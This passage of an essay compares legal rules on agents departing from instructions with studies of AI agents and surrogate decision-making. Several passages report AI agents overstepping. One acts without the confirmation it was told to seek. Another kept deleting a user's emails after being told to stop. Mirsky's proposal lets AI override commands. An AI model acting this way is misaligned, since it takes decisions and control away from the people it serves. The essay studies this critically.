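Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied the rule to a firm of tax advisers in *Steuerberaterhaftung* (2014). A client had moved his main home for private reasons but kept his flat near work, and he wanted to deduct the cost of running two households. The tax office refused. The firm filed an objection on his instructions, but the tax office kept to its view, which settled case law supported. In February 2009 the firm withdrew the objection without consulting him. Three weeks later Germany's highest tax court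 reversed its case law in favour of people in his position, and he sued the firm for the tax he could have saved.

The BGH did not blame the firm for failing to see the reversal coming, and thought the firm had probably assumed the client would agree to withdraw. It still upheld an award of €1,108.06 against the firm. An instruction to file an objection normally means the adviser should also pursue it. The firm had enough time to ask the client, and had not argued that waiting was dangerous. The judges reasoned that the client bears the costs and the risk of failure, so the basic decisions are his, even if the adviser knows more about tax.

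What the client would have said did matter at a later stage of the case. If he would have agreed to the withdrawal, the failure to ask him did not cause his loss, and the firm owed him nothing. The judges thought he would probably have refused, because he had objected even though the case law was against him, and withdrawing saved him no money. His hypothetical answer therefore affected whether the firm owed compensation, but it could not make the withdrawal permissible. This is close to the modest role for hypothetical consent suggested by Enoch's comparison with boxing, in which it affects how serious a departure is.

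Engelmann thinks an agent's duty of care can sometimes require him to depart from an instruction that he can see has gone wrong, depending on all the circumstances. But in 1903 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, held that section 665 did not oblige a bank to hold back a transfer after learning that the recipient had stopped paying its debts. Many customers would have wanted the bank to hold the money back. Engelmann also reports a case from the same year about a man who had been asked to keep a large sum of money safe. He had put it in a reputable bank, where he could withdraw it at any time. Because business custom made this an acceptable way to keep the money, the judges found that he had not departed from his instructions. He therefore needed no hypothetical approval.

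### The Swiss rule and the cautious investor

Article 397 of the Swiss code, in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), lets an agent deviate from instructions only so far as circumstances prevent him from getting the principal's permission and he "may safely assume" that she would have given it. The word "safely" suggests that he must be more confident than a German agent, but that may only be the translator's choice. The French wording in droit-bilingue.ch's *Code des obligations* (1911) is "il y a lieu d'admettre", or roughly "there is reason to suppose". The French text also refers to "precise" instructions, which would include an instruction to use a named train.

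Under the second paragraph of article 397, an agent who departs from an instruction without meeting these conditions, and harms the principal, has performed his task only if he accepts liability for the damage. In Swiss judgments collected by Omnilex, a legal database, judges presume that an agent who ignored an instruction was at fault. He can escape liability by proving that he was not to blame or that the principal approved. Silence can count as approval. Many Swiss banks have terms under which customers who don't object to a statement within a set time are taken to have approved the transactions on it, and the courts accept such terms.

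*Faute grave et calcul du dommage* (Bretton-Chevallier, 2008) describes a 2008 case in which an asset management company departed from a client's instructions simply because it thought it knew better. The client entrusted 500,000 francs to the company in September 2000. From its three risk profiles she chose the "balanced" one, which promised a fairly defensive approach and limited risk. In 2001 the company moved to a very aggressive strategy, with 70 per cent of her money in shares and up to 20 per cent in a single security. By September 2002 she had 215,600 francs left.

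The Swiss Federal Supreme Court treated the client's choice of investment profile as an instruction and the company's departure from it as gross fault, so a clause excluding the company's liability did not protect it. The company argued that she had suffered no loss, because the portfolio had since grown to about 610,000 francs. The court rejected this and measured the damage as of the date she ended the contract, so gains made after the company stopped managing her money could not make up for its departure from her instruction.

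The judges did mention other grounds for setting an instruction aside. An agent may take urgent measures to protect the client's interests, and need not follow instructions that are illegal, immoral or unreasonable. Bretton-Chevallier points out that "unreasonable" is vague, so that exception could be wide, and welcomes it for the sake of managers whose clients keep interfering. If courts read it broadly, agents could often rely on it, because an agent who wants to depart from an instruction usually thinks that following it would be unreasonable. He would no longer have to consider whether the principal agrees.

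### California's rule about interests

California has had a differently worded rule, headed *Power to disobey instructions*, since 1872. Section 2320, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists as current in January 2026, allows an agent to disobey instructions when doing so is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The section doesn't mention what the principal would approve of.

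The difference matters when people would choose something that isn't good for them. Suppose a woman has told her broker never to sell her shares in the company her grandfather founded. While she is on a long flight, news breaks that will make the shares worthless by evening. Under the Californian rule the broker may sell, at least if her interest means her financial interest. Under the German rule he may not, if he knows that she would rather lose the money than be the one who sold. The German rule may also allow a departure that the Californian rule doesn't. If she has told an assistant to give £500 to an earthquake appeal and a second earthquake strikes, she might approve of giving £1,000, but it would be hard to call the larger gift clearly in her interest.

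German law disregards a person's contrary will in some narrow circumstances. LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* contains the rules for people who step in for someone else without a mandate. They may act against that person's will to fulfil the person's legal duty to support a relative, or a duty whose performance is in the public interest, if the duty would otherwise not be fulfilled in time. In these cases the intervention protects other people. Under the same rules, someone who intervenes to ward off a danger to the other person is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

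None of the three rules would clearly let Mara's assistant buy the Thursday ticket during the interviews. The assistant comes closest under section 665, since it has no reason to suspect that there is a sister and could reasonably assume that Mara would approve. But it would have to message her and wait unless delay would be dangerous, and it is doubtful that the risk of a higher fare counts as danger. Under article 397, it would have to be unable to get her permission, which it can't know until it tries. In California, it would also have to be clear that Thursday was in her interest, and the email shows only that the meeting has moved.

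### Refusals of treatment

People write advance refusals of medical treatment for times when nobody can ask them. The Mental Capacity Act makes these refusals binding, but under section 25(4)(c) a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected their decision if they had anticipated them.

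The official code of practice for the Act gives the example of Mr Moss, who is HIV positive and has refused certain antiretroviral drugs in advance because he doesn't want to be a guinea pig. Five years later, he is seriously ill and keeps losing consciousness, and the drugs have improved greatly. His doctors and his partner agree that he might well have decided differently if he had known about the new drugs, so the doctors give them to him. If he regains capacity, he can refuse them.

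The exception is wider than section 665 in one respect. A German agent has to believe that the principal would approve of what he plans to do, but an English doctor needs only reasonable grounds to think that the new circumstances would have affected the patient's decision, even if nobody can say what the patient would have decided instead. Once the refusal lapses, the doctor decides according to the patient's best interests.

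The Act also distributes the risk of error differently. A doctor is not liable for treating a patient unless satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and is not liable for withholding treatment if he reasonably believes that one exists. Either way, the patient bears most of the consequences of an honest mistake. This makes sense if frightened doctors would otherwise do whatever is least likely to get them sued, but it also means that the person who wrote the refusal can't rely on the threat of damages to make others read it carefully. She can protect herself better by naming the developments she has thought of, because this shows that she anticipated them.

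### A refusal of blood after a change of faith

Before the Act existed, an English judge had to decide in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003) whether a refusal of treatment still applied after the patient's circumstances had changed. A 24-year-old woman from a Muslim family had become a Jehovah's Witness, like her mother. In 2001 she signed a form refusing blood transfusions in all circumstances. Two years later she was critically ill and unable to decide, and her doctors thought she might die without blood. Her father asked the court to allow a transfusion. He said she had become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam as a condition of the marriage, and stopped going to the Witnesses' meetings.

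Mr Justice Munby ruled that the doctors could treat her. Her refusal rested entirely on her faith as a Jehovah's Witness, so it ceased to apply when she decided to abandon that faith. Under the form she had signed, the refusal would remain in force until she revoked it in writing, which she had not done. Munby held that this condition had no effect, because a competent adult can change her mind at any time without any formality. English law therefore doesn't let people bind themselves as Odysseus did, at least while they still have the capacity to reconsider.

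The woman never said that she would now accept blood, but Munby inferred from her conduct that she had given up the only reason for her refusal. While she was well, she had chosen a different religion and begun to live by that choice. The decision therefore did not rest on hypothetical consent, because Munby did not have to imagine what a better-informed version of her would have wanted. The inference would have been much weaker if she had also feared infected blood.

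Under the Act, a court could reach the same result without section 25(4)(c). A refusal is also invalid if the person has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision, and planning a life in another faith probably qualifies.

Munby also ruled that once there is real doubt about whether a refusal still applies, those relying on it must prove that it does with convincing evidence, and any remaining doubt counts in favour of preserving life. German law instead puts the burden of proof on the agent who departs from an instruction. The difference is defensible because a mistake can't be corrected if the patient dies for lack of blood, as the majority in *Cruzan* argued about withdrawing life support. But a transfusion given to a Jehovah's Witness who still believed it was forbidden can't be undone either.

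### Margo

The woman in *HE* changed her mind while she was competent. Philosophers disagree about what to do when someone's outlook changes because she has lost competence. Their main example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in 1991. Margo opened her detective novels at random places, painted much the same picture over and over, and enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

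Ronald Dworkin took up Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure, and is as cheerful as ever.

Dworkin argues that treating Margo would violate her autonomy. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her present enjoyment is not a new decision that replaces the old one. He also argues that treatment may not be good for her. People have experiential interests, in enjoying what they do, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they believe to be good. Margo's critical interests still matter although she has forgotten them, much as it can matter to people what happens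 to their children after they die. If she thought that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, prolonging her life with dementia harms those interests. Dworkin accepts that others might have good reasons not to follow her instructions, but he thinks they should admit that they would be overriding her autonomy.

Replying to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser doubts that most people care as much as he supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take things as they come. She also notes that people often write directives with little idea of what dementia is like. No doctor has to check their understanding, as a doctor would before an operation, and by the time they could learn from experience they can no longer revise the document. Dresser thinks that Margo's present life is plainly good for her and that this gives others a strong reason to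 protect it. Her argument doesn't depend on doubts about whether the patient is the same person before and after dementia.

Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between theirs in 1999. She argued that many people with moderate Alzheimer's can still value things, for instance by taking pride in helping others, even if they can no longer work out how to act on their values. On this view, carers should defer to those present values. This protects Margo only if she values her painting and her novels, rather than merely enjoying them.

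The law on unforeseen circumstances resolves only part of the dispute. Margo wrote her imagined document for the time when she would have Alzheimer's, but she may not have foreseen being happy. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, section 25(4)(c) would apply, because she did not anticipate her contentment and it would probably have affected her decision. If she wrote "even if I seem perfectly happy", the section would not apply, and anyone who wanted to treat her would need a different argument. Her own behaviour might also invalidate the refusal. In a 2021 case about an elderly Jehovah's Witness with dementia, Mr Justice Poole held that conduct after the loss of capacity can be clearly inconsistent with a refusal. It is uncertain whether Margo's enjoyment of everyday things, such as sandwiches, would be enough.

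### Instructions in a trust

The instructions in a trust may have to last for decades after the death of the settlor, the person who wrote them. The trustee, who manages the property, can't consult the settlor by then, so under American law the trustee goes to a judge. Under section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000 that most states have adopted, a court may change the terms if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change will further the trust's purposes. The change must follow the settlor's "probable intention" as far as practicable.

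Courts did this long before the code. Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, left shares in the company that published his newspaper, the *World*, in trust for his family. His will forbade the trustees to sell them. By 1931 the newspaper was losing so much money that the trustees turned to a New York court, where Judge James Foley allowed a sale. He held that Pulitzer's main purpose had been to provide for his family, and that such a capable businessman could not have wanted to keep the newspaper out of vanity if it would ruin the estate.

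But Pulitzer had also urged his descendants to preserve the *World*, and wrote that he had kept it going from motives higher than gain. If that was his main purpose, selling the newspaper defeated it. The judge faced the same difficulty as Greenawalt's basketball player, whose shot was justified on one account of the coach's aim but not on another. Section 412 gives the choice to a judge with no stake in the outcome, after the people affected have had a chance to object, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

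The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), an influential summary of the case law, lets a trustee depart from the terms of the trust without a court's permission in an emergency if there is no opportunity to apply for it first. The trustee is then in much the same position as an agent under section 665 who can't safely wait for an answer.

The conditions for departing, and the person who pays for a wrong guess, vary between the rules as follows.

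| Rule | Unforeseen fact | Evidence of approval | Inability to ask | Notice | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 665 | facts the principal doesn't know | the agent may assume she would approve | necessary only for acting without an answer, when delay is dangerous | before departing, unless delay is dangerous | the agent, unless he proves the conditions |
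| Swiss Code of Obligations, article 397 | a situation the principal doesn't know | the agent may assume she would have given permission | always necessary | no separate duty in the article | the agent, if the conditions fail and he can't disprove fault |
| California Civil Code, section 2320 | not required | not required, but her interest must be clear | always necessary, through lack of time | no duty in the section | not settled by the section |
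| Mental Capacity Act, section 25(4)(c) | circumstances the patient did not anticipate | reasonable grounds to think they would have affected the decision | the patient lacks capacity | none, though doctors can ask a court | mostly the patient, if the doctor acts in good faith |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 412 | circumstances the settlor did not anticipate | the settlor's purposes and probable intention | not required, but the settlor is often dead | an application to a court | mostly the beneficiaries, once a court has approved |

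## Do people want their instructions followed to the letter?

The German and Swiss rules let an agent act on approval that the principal would have given. They don't address whether she wants anyone to guess what she would approve. Mara, for example, may have a view about that, separate from her views about trains.

In Japa Pallikkathayil's example, a colleague would gladly lend you a book but resents your taking it without asking. She wants you to have the book if you need it, but she also wants to be the one who decides. Taking it without asking satisfies only the first wish.

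A defender of hypothetical consent can reply that the question is whether she would agree to your taking the book without asking her, not whether she would lend it to you, and she wouldn't agree. This answers the objection, but it requires the agent to know more. An assistant that knew about Mara's sister, and correctly predicted that Mara would buy both tickets, would still not know whether she would mind its buying them unasked. Her diary and past trips are evidence of which trains she wants, but little evidence of how much she wants to be consulted.

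The two kinds of wish can also conflict the other way round. A man may tell his doctor that he doesn't want to be resuscitated but still want his wife to decide when the time comes, even if she chooses resuscitation. A doctor who follows his refusal to the letter gives him the outcome he chose but ignores his wish that his wife decide.

### How much leeway patients give

In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues published interviews with 150 mentally competent dialysis patients. They asked each patient whether he or she would want to continue dialysis after developing advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39 per cent said no leeway, 19 per cent said a little, 11 per cent said a lot and 31 per cent said complete leeway.

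So one patient may mean "stop the dialysis" as an order, while another means it as little more than a suggestion. Because 70 per cent of the patients chose one of the two extremes, a surrogate who assumed moderate leeway would have been wrong about most of them.

Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked patients in two large American studies whether, if they became unable to decide for themselves, others should follow their stated preference about resuscitation or let their family and doctor decide. Of the 646 seriously ill patients, 78 per cent chose family and doctor, as did 71 per cent of the 513 older patients. These figures probably overstate how many people would accept being overruled, because the question offered no middle option and someone who trusts her family to decide may expect them to follow her stated preference.

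Later evidence concerns a related question, whether surrogates may enrol people in medical research against their stated wishes. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* compared a control group with people who had taken part in "democratic deliberation" about the issue. Deliberation made people more willing to give surrogates this leeway for a study involving a lumbar puncture, both immediately afterwards and a month later. For a vaccine study, the effect faded within the month. For a risky gene transfer study, it appeared only a month later, when 71 per cent of those who had deliberated would give leeway. The effect of deliberation was uneven, but people's willingness to give leeway doesn't seem to come only from answering without thinking.

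However, a father who tells an interviewer that his daughter may depart from his instructions hasn't given her permission to do so. He has to tell her or write it down. Some directives now contain such a statement. According to *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia*, one version of the Dartmouth Dementia Directive gives the person's chosen proxy complete leeway, because it states that it is guidance and doesn't limit the proxy's authority. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* reports that Maryland began revising its form to encourage people to say whether they want their living wills read literally.

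### What people want from AI agents

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that came close to testing the colleague's complaint on AI users. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, they showed 30 students and professionals logs of an agent at work over a simulated week. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking and reports this afterwards. The new session doesn't clash with anything.

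When an agent in these logs stopped respecting the user's wishes about how far it should go, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When an agent started respecting them again, trust rose by only 1.27. After a single lapse and recovery, trust averaged 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start. The participants were judging an imaginary user's agent, and in the language-class log the user had stated the rule explicitly. The result shows that people mind a broken rule about asking even when the outcome is fine, but not how much they mind when they never stated the rule.

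Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students a real agent, OpenClaw, and five tasks. In one task, the students had it write an email to a professor and send it from a test account. All 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, and they rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 out of 5 on average. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and the agent did so, but the student still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

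Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The email's quality may have contributed, since students rated it the least successful of the five tasks. But the stakes alone don't explain the reaction. When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, an error could have lowered the student's grade, yet the wish to be asked averaged only 2.40. In that task the agent gave advice that the student still had to act on, whereas a student can't unsend an email to a professor.

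People don't want an agent to ask about everything, either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. One version asked for approval of every message, one never asked, and one asked only when it detected sensitive information. People trusted the selective version more than the one that always asked, and felt more in control of it. They were also better at spotting private information about to leak, perhaps because the rarer requests held their attention. The timing of requests matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81 per cent of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps, and doing so shortened the tasks by 13.54 per cent.

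*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest range of tasks. In its survey, 289 American adults each rated nine of 45 everyday tasks. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health tasks. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final decision. Yet only 8.8 per cent of the written answers included an explicit request to review the work, approve it or make the final decision, while 48 per cent included a request for the agent to carry out the task itself. People who didn't mention approval may not care about it, or they may take it for granted, as the student with the email seems to have done.

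In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied help that nobody had requested. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten AI models and rejected 3,575, and 61 per cent of those rejections were because the model had acted too early or gone too far. In the researchers' example, an upcoming trip may justify reminding someone to buy supplies, but not buying them. The percentage depends on the models' habits as well as people's preferences, because a model that usually acts will seldom be rejected for doing nothing.

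These studies cover when an agent should check before doing what it was told, or whether it should offer something extra. None of them tested Sehgal's question with AI users. Little is still known about how much leeway people would give an agent to go against a clear instruction after circumstances have changed.

### Dogs that refuse commands

Guide dogs are trained to disobey unsafe commands. If a handler says "forward" when a car is approaching, the dog refuses to move. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems need a similar ability and describes it in five steps. The agent keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out the handler's immediate goal, infers how she plans to reach it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the agent mediates by proposing an alternative, asking the handler, or overriding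 the command if necessary.

Mara's assistant would go wrong at the third step by inferring a plan that includes a meeting but not her sister. Mediation could still correct the mistake if the assistant asked Mara before buying anything.

The handler took on the dog knowing that it would refuse unsafe commands, which is part of the reason for having one. Nobody has to guess whether she would approve, even if she didn't foresee this particular car. Her agreement is also easy to give because it covers so little. The dog stops, she notices at once, and she decides what to do next. She hasn't agreed to let it lead her to a different shop because the bread there is better.

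Mirsky extends the idea to a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and to a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit for a passenger in a medical crisis. Both actions may well be right, but unless the owner or passenger agreed to them beforehand, only the lives at risk can justify them.

Blind people who use AI agents on a computer seem to want less initiative from them than a guide dog shows. An agent's click settles a decision in a way that a dog's refusal to cross the road does not. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), participants wanted the agent to explain and confirm before it deleted files, changed settings or did anything else that was hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

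### Permission given in advance

Suppose Mara did say, when she hired the assistant, "If plans change, use your judgement." The assistant reads the organiser's email, can't reach her and books Thursday. She actually agreed to let it decide in cases like this, so it doesn't have to argue that she would have agreed. The main objection to hypothetical consent was that, in Enoch's terms, a normative power has to be exercised to have its usual effect, and Mara exercised hers when she gave that instruction. She also keeps her sovereignty, since having the last say over her own affairs includes being able to hand some of them to somebody else.

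The assistant still has to infer what Mara wants, because using its judgement on her behalf mostly means doing that. But the inference now only guides the decision, and her permission authorises it. If the inference is wrong, Mara misses the visit with her sister whether or not she gave permission. If she did give it, she can call the assistant unlucky, or careless if the visit was in her calendar, but she can't complain that it had no right to choose.

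Permission makes the same difference when two fathers have refused dialysis and their daughters believe, on equally good evidence, that their fathers would now want it. If one father gave his daughter complete leeway and the other gave his none, only the first daughter has her father's consent to override his refusal.

The original objection to hypothetical consent applies in full to policies too, as when an agent without a permission claims that its principal would have given it if asked. That claim may also be false. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for an assistant that could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data. For each kind of action they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never"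 for 16 and "allow" for 10.

When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond its task, the same people approved 133 out of 199. All 31 who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport said yes. Yan treats these approvals as a weakness, because this group blocked overreaching actions about 20 percentage points less often than people who had to approve every action. Some may have approved without thinking. But the same pattern could come from people like Pallikkathayil's colleague, who says yes whenever you ask but still insists that you ask.

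### How specific the permission must be

Suppose Mara tells her assistant, "If the meeting moves to Thursday, book the 9:10 on Thursday." The assistant has nothing to judge, and booking that ticket when the meeting moves doesn't depart from her instructions. If she says "Do whatever you think best" instead, that covers the Thursday ticket, but taken literally it also covers selling her car. She wasn't thinking of her car when she said it, so the assistant would have to guess what she would have said about the sale before treating it as permitted, and the permission was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

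A useful permission specifies the change that triggers it, the action the assistant may take and a limit. Mara might say, "If a meeting moves, move my train, but don't spend more than £80 and don't cancel anything." *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember users' preferences, has three ready-made settings. A "reactive" assistant looks things up but asks before each draft, change or outward action. A "self-directed" one also drafts and makes routine changes to records without asking. An "autonomous" one does everything and reports afterwards. Under the self-directed setting, Mara's assistant could draft a reply to the organiser but would presumably have to ask before buying a ticket.

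Broad categories can still combine things that people would want to keep apart. Yan's single rule for spending covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Mara's assistant may have her card and her authority to buy train tickets and still not know whether it may buy one she didn't ask for.

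Even someone who words an instruction carefully won't foresee every case. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that no advance directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every clinical situation. Permissions have the same problem. Suppose all Mara's meetings were in England when she said "if plans change", and the organiser now moves one to Singapore, at a fare of £3,000. Her words cover the flight, but it is doubtful that her permission does. The assistant should ask her, because predicting that she would extend the permission only establishes hypothetical consent, which doesn't remove the doubt.

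Mara can also narrow the permission with a later instruction. If she says "Book the 9:10 on Tuesday," the permission still applies, because she gave it with ordinary instructions like this in mind. If she adds "whatever happens," she suspends it for that trip.

### Taking the permission back

Mara can normally withdraw her permission whenever she likes. If Mr Justice Munby was right that a competent adult can abandon a refusal of a blood transfusion without any formality, it should be at least as easy to cancel an arrangement about trains. Once she writes "leave my ticket alone", the assistant can't rely on what she said when she hired it.

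Guide dogs are a partial exception. If the handler repeats "forward" while the car is still coming, the dog should refuse again. Like Odysseus, she has accepted that her orders will briefly be disregarded, though she can leave the dog at home the next day. The arrangement is defensible because she knows in advance that she will sometimes give the command without seeing the danger. Mara has made no such arrangement, and she could correct her own mistake by reading one email.

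The principal also has to know what the assistant is doing before she can object to it. Eight of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study were surprised to find that the agent had written a schedule to a file without telling them. The file was harmless, but an agent that relocates meetings or rebooks trains without telling her takes away her chance to withdraw. It should report each departure from her instructions while she can still reverse it, and it has to stop when she tells it to. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent then began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

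Patients who give their surrogates leeway face a harder problem, because the permission takes effect when they can no longer withdraw it. They can protect themselves only by setting limits beforehand, for instance by allowing a daughter to accept antibiotics but not a feeding tube. Dutch law lets a healthcare provider depart from a directive for "well-founded reasons", even if the patient never agreed to that leeway. A doctor who relies on the law in such a case needs some justification other than the patient's consent.

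## How accurately can relatives or AI systems predict a particular person's wishes?

A daughter whose father gives her complete leeway over his treatment still has to work out what he would want. Mara's assistant has the same task if Mara told it to use its judgment. Most of the evidence on how well people and machines make such predictions comes from medicine, where substituted judgment requires families to predict a patient's wishes.

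### Relatives

Researchers test surrogates on patients who can still answer, because nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of someone in a coma. The patient reads about an imagined illness and says whether he would want a certain treatment. His surrogate reads the same description separately and predicts his answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake, and he is asked whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped.

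*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint by default, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Shalowitz and colleagues noted a year later that several studies had found doctors even less accurate.

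Results vary a good deal around that average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies whose scenarios involved dementia or similar conditions, in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Two of the studies suggest that talking helps. In 1994 Sulmasy and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. In 1997 Matheis-Kraft and a colleague found the same of surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher. Sulmasy's result could also be because people who discuss dying already know each other unusually well.

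Peter Ditto and colleagues tested the effect of communication in a larger randomised trial, published in 2001. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates these patients had chosen. Each surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group did this unaided. The other surrogates first read an advance directive the patient had completed, about either specific scenarios or general values, and some also discussed it with the patient.

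None of these aids significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario. Yet pairs in which the patient had never completed a directive before felt, after the discussion, that the surrogate understood the patient better. A surrogate's confidence after a good conversation is therefore poor evidence that she will predict correctly.

### Why relatives get it wrong

Surrogates make some of these mistakes because they assume the patient wants what they themselves want, which psychologists call projection. Angela Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues showed this in 2001 by asking surrogates for their own preferences as well as their predictions. Among 361 older patients and their surrogates, the predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'.

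Projection is a reasonable method, because close relatives often want the same things, and Fagerlin and colleagues found that it produced correct predictions more often than going against one's own preference did. But it can be less accurate than predicting the majority's choice for every patient. Suppose 70 per cent of people would refuse a certain treatment. Predicting "refuse" for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time. If a surrogate reports her own preference, and it has no connection with the patient's, she is right when both would refuse (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and when both would accept (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or 58 per cent of the time. A daughter has more in common with her father than a stranger has, so she should do better than 58 per cent, but she needs to know quite a lot about him to exceed 70 per cent.

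Shalowitz and colleagues tried something close to that simple strategy. They used published surveys to build a rule that makes the same prediction for every patient in a given scenario. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, so for those the rule went by whether the description of the outlook was hopeful or bleak. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4 per cent. Both scores are higher than 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier and dealt with familiar things such as comas and resuscitation.

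So on average, surrogates who knew the patient predicted no better than a rule that ignored who the patient was. Their knowledge may still have helped in some cases. The rule is wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, such as someone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma for religious reasons. Surrogates may be right about those patients but wrong about some with more typical wishes, because they project their own wishes onto them. Surrogates and the rule would then be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different patients, and a surrogate who also saw the rule's prediction might do better than either alone.

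### When patients change their minds

A surrogate's correct prediction may become wrong if the patient changes his mind before the decision is made. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 70 per cent of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time. That research, a 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, found that the studies differed too much in their methods and intervals to yield one reliable estimate. It also found that seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than healthy older people, and that refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

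If 30 out of 100 patients would answer differently next year, a perfect prediction of today's answers would be right for only 70 of them next year. This limits any method that relies on old material, including an advance directive or an archive of emails. It doesn't explain why surrogates were right only 68 per cent of the time, because in most of those tests the patient and the surrogate answered at about the same time.

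Some preferences are unstable because they rest on a mistake. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over, of whom 65.2 per cent said they would want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Respondents also estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after receiving CPR outside hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8 per cent. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents chose the correct range, up to 25 per cent, and they were about 18 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse resuscitation.

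Predictions are difficult to score when a person's stated wish rests on a factual mistake. Suppose a woman says she wants resuscitation because she thinks it usually works, and her husband predicts that she would refuse it, because he knows the odds and how she would respond to them. Researchers would mark him wrong because they asked him to predict what she said, and he predicted what she would want if she knew the odds. His answer may still be more useful to a surrogate deciding at a hospital bedside.

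### Predicting treatment choices from other people's

Since a crude rule predicted patients' wishes as well as families did, a more refined one might outperform them. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about which treatments they would want in which circumstances, and record their age, sex, religion and other characteristics. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, and the program would show what similar people tend to choose. In an example from Shalowitz and colleagues, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease has pneumonia. If 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, Shalowitz and colleagues would take this as strong evidence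 that he would too.

Starke and colleagues used machine learning to build the first working predictor of this kind, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each person said they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the sort of information found in medical records, and a third also used richer information about the person's preferences. To score the models fairly, they divided the sample into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four.

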